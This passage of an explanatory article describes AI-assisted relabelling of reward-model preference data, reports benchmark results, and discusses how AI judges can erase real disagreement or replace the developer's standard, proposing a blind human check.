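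The researchers then tested a reward model on the trusted set. They retrieved eight similar unchecked pairs for each pair it got wrong, and four for each pair it got right with 60% confidence. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. The researchers ran this cycle eight times. The second stage involved no people, and kept labels without further checks when they matched confident predictions from the best reward model.

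Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model, based on Qwen3 and trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model they list, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. They also compared several reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, and none of those with altered losses beat the original on average. They caution that this comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that better data can matter more than a better loss.

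The second stage still assumes that easily learned labels are correct, so it does not catch any bias that the reward model shares with the original labels. The trusted set limits this problem only to the extent that the human labellers noticed the bias.

Relabelling also removes real disagreement. Suppose 62% of people prefer one kind of answer. Among 100 similar pairs with one vote each, about 62 labels favour it, and a reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.5. An AI judge that always sides with the majority would label all 100 pairs in its favour, and the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued. The judge is right about which answer is more popular, but its labels overstate how many people prefer it.

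An AI judge may also apply a different standard from the one a developer wants. In Jha's study, all three AI judges agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts. The usual tests can't show whether the judge's standard has replaced the developer's, because AI judges also score the results. GPT-4 judged HH-Clean, and the main judge of PLC-DPO was a reward model trained largely on AI-curated labels.

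A direct check would be to show people a sample of the relabelled pairs, with both labels hidden, and collect several votes on each pair. If nearly everyone picks the new choice, the relabelling has removed an error. If the votes split, it has replaced one person's preference with the judge's. Collecting five votes on each of 500 pairs would take 2,500 judgements, less than 2% of the number used to build HH-RLHF.
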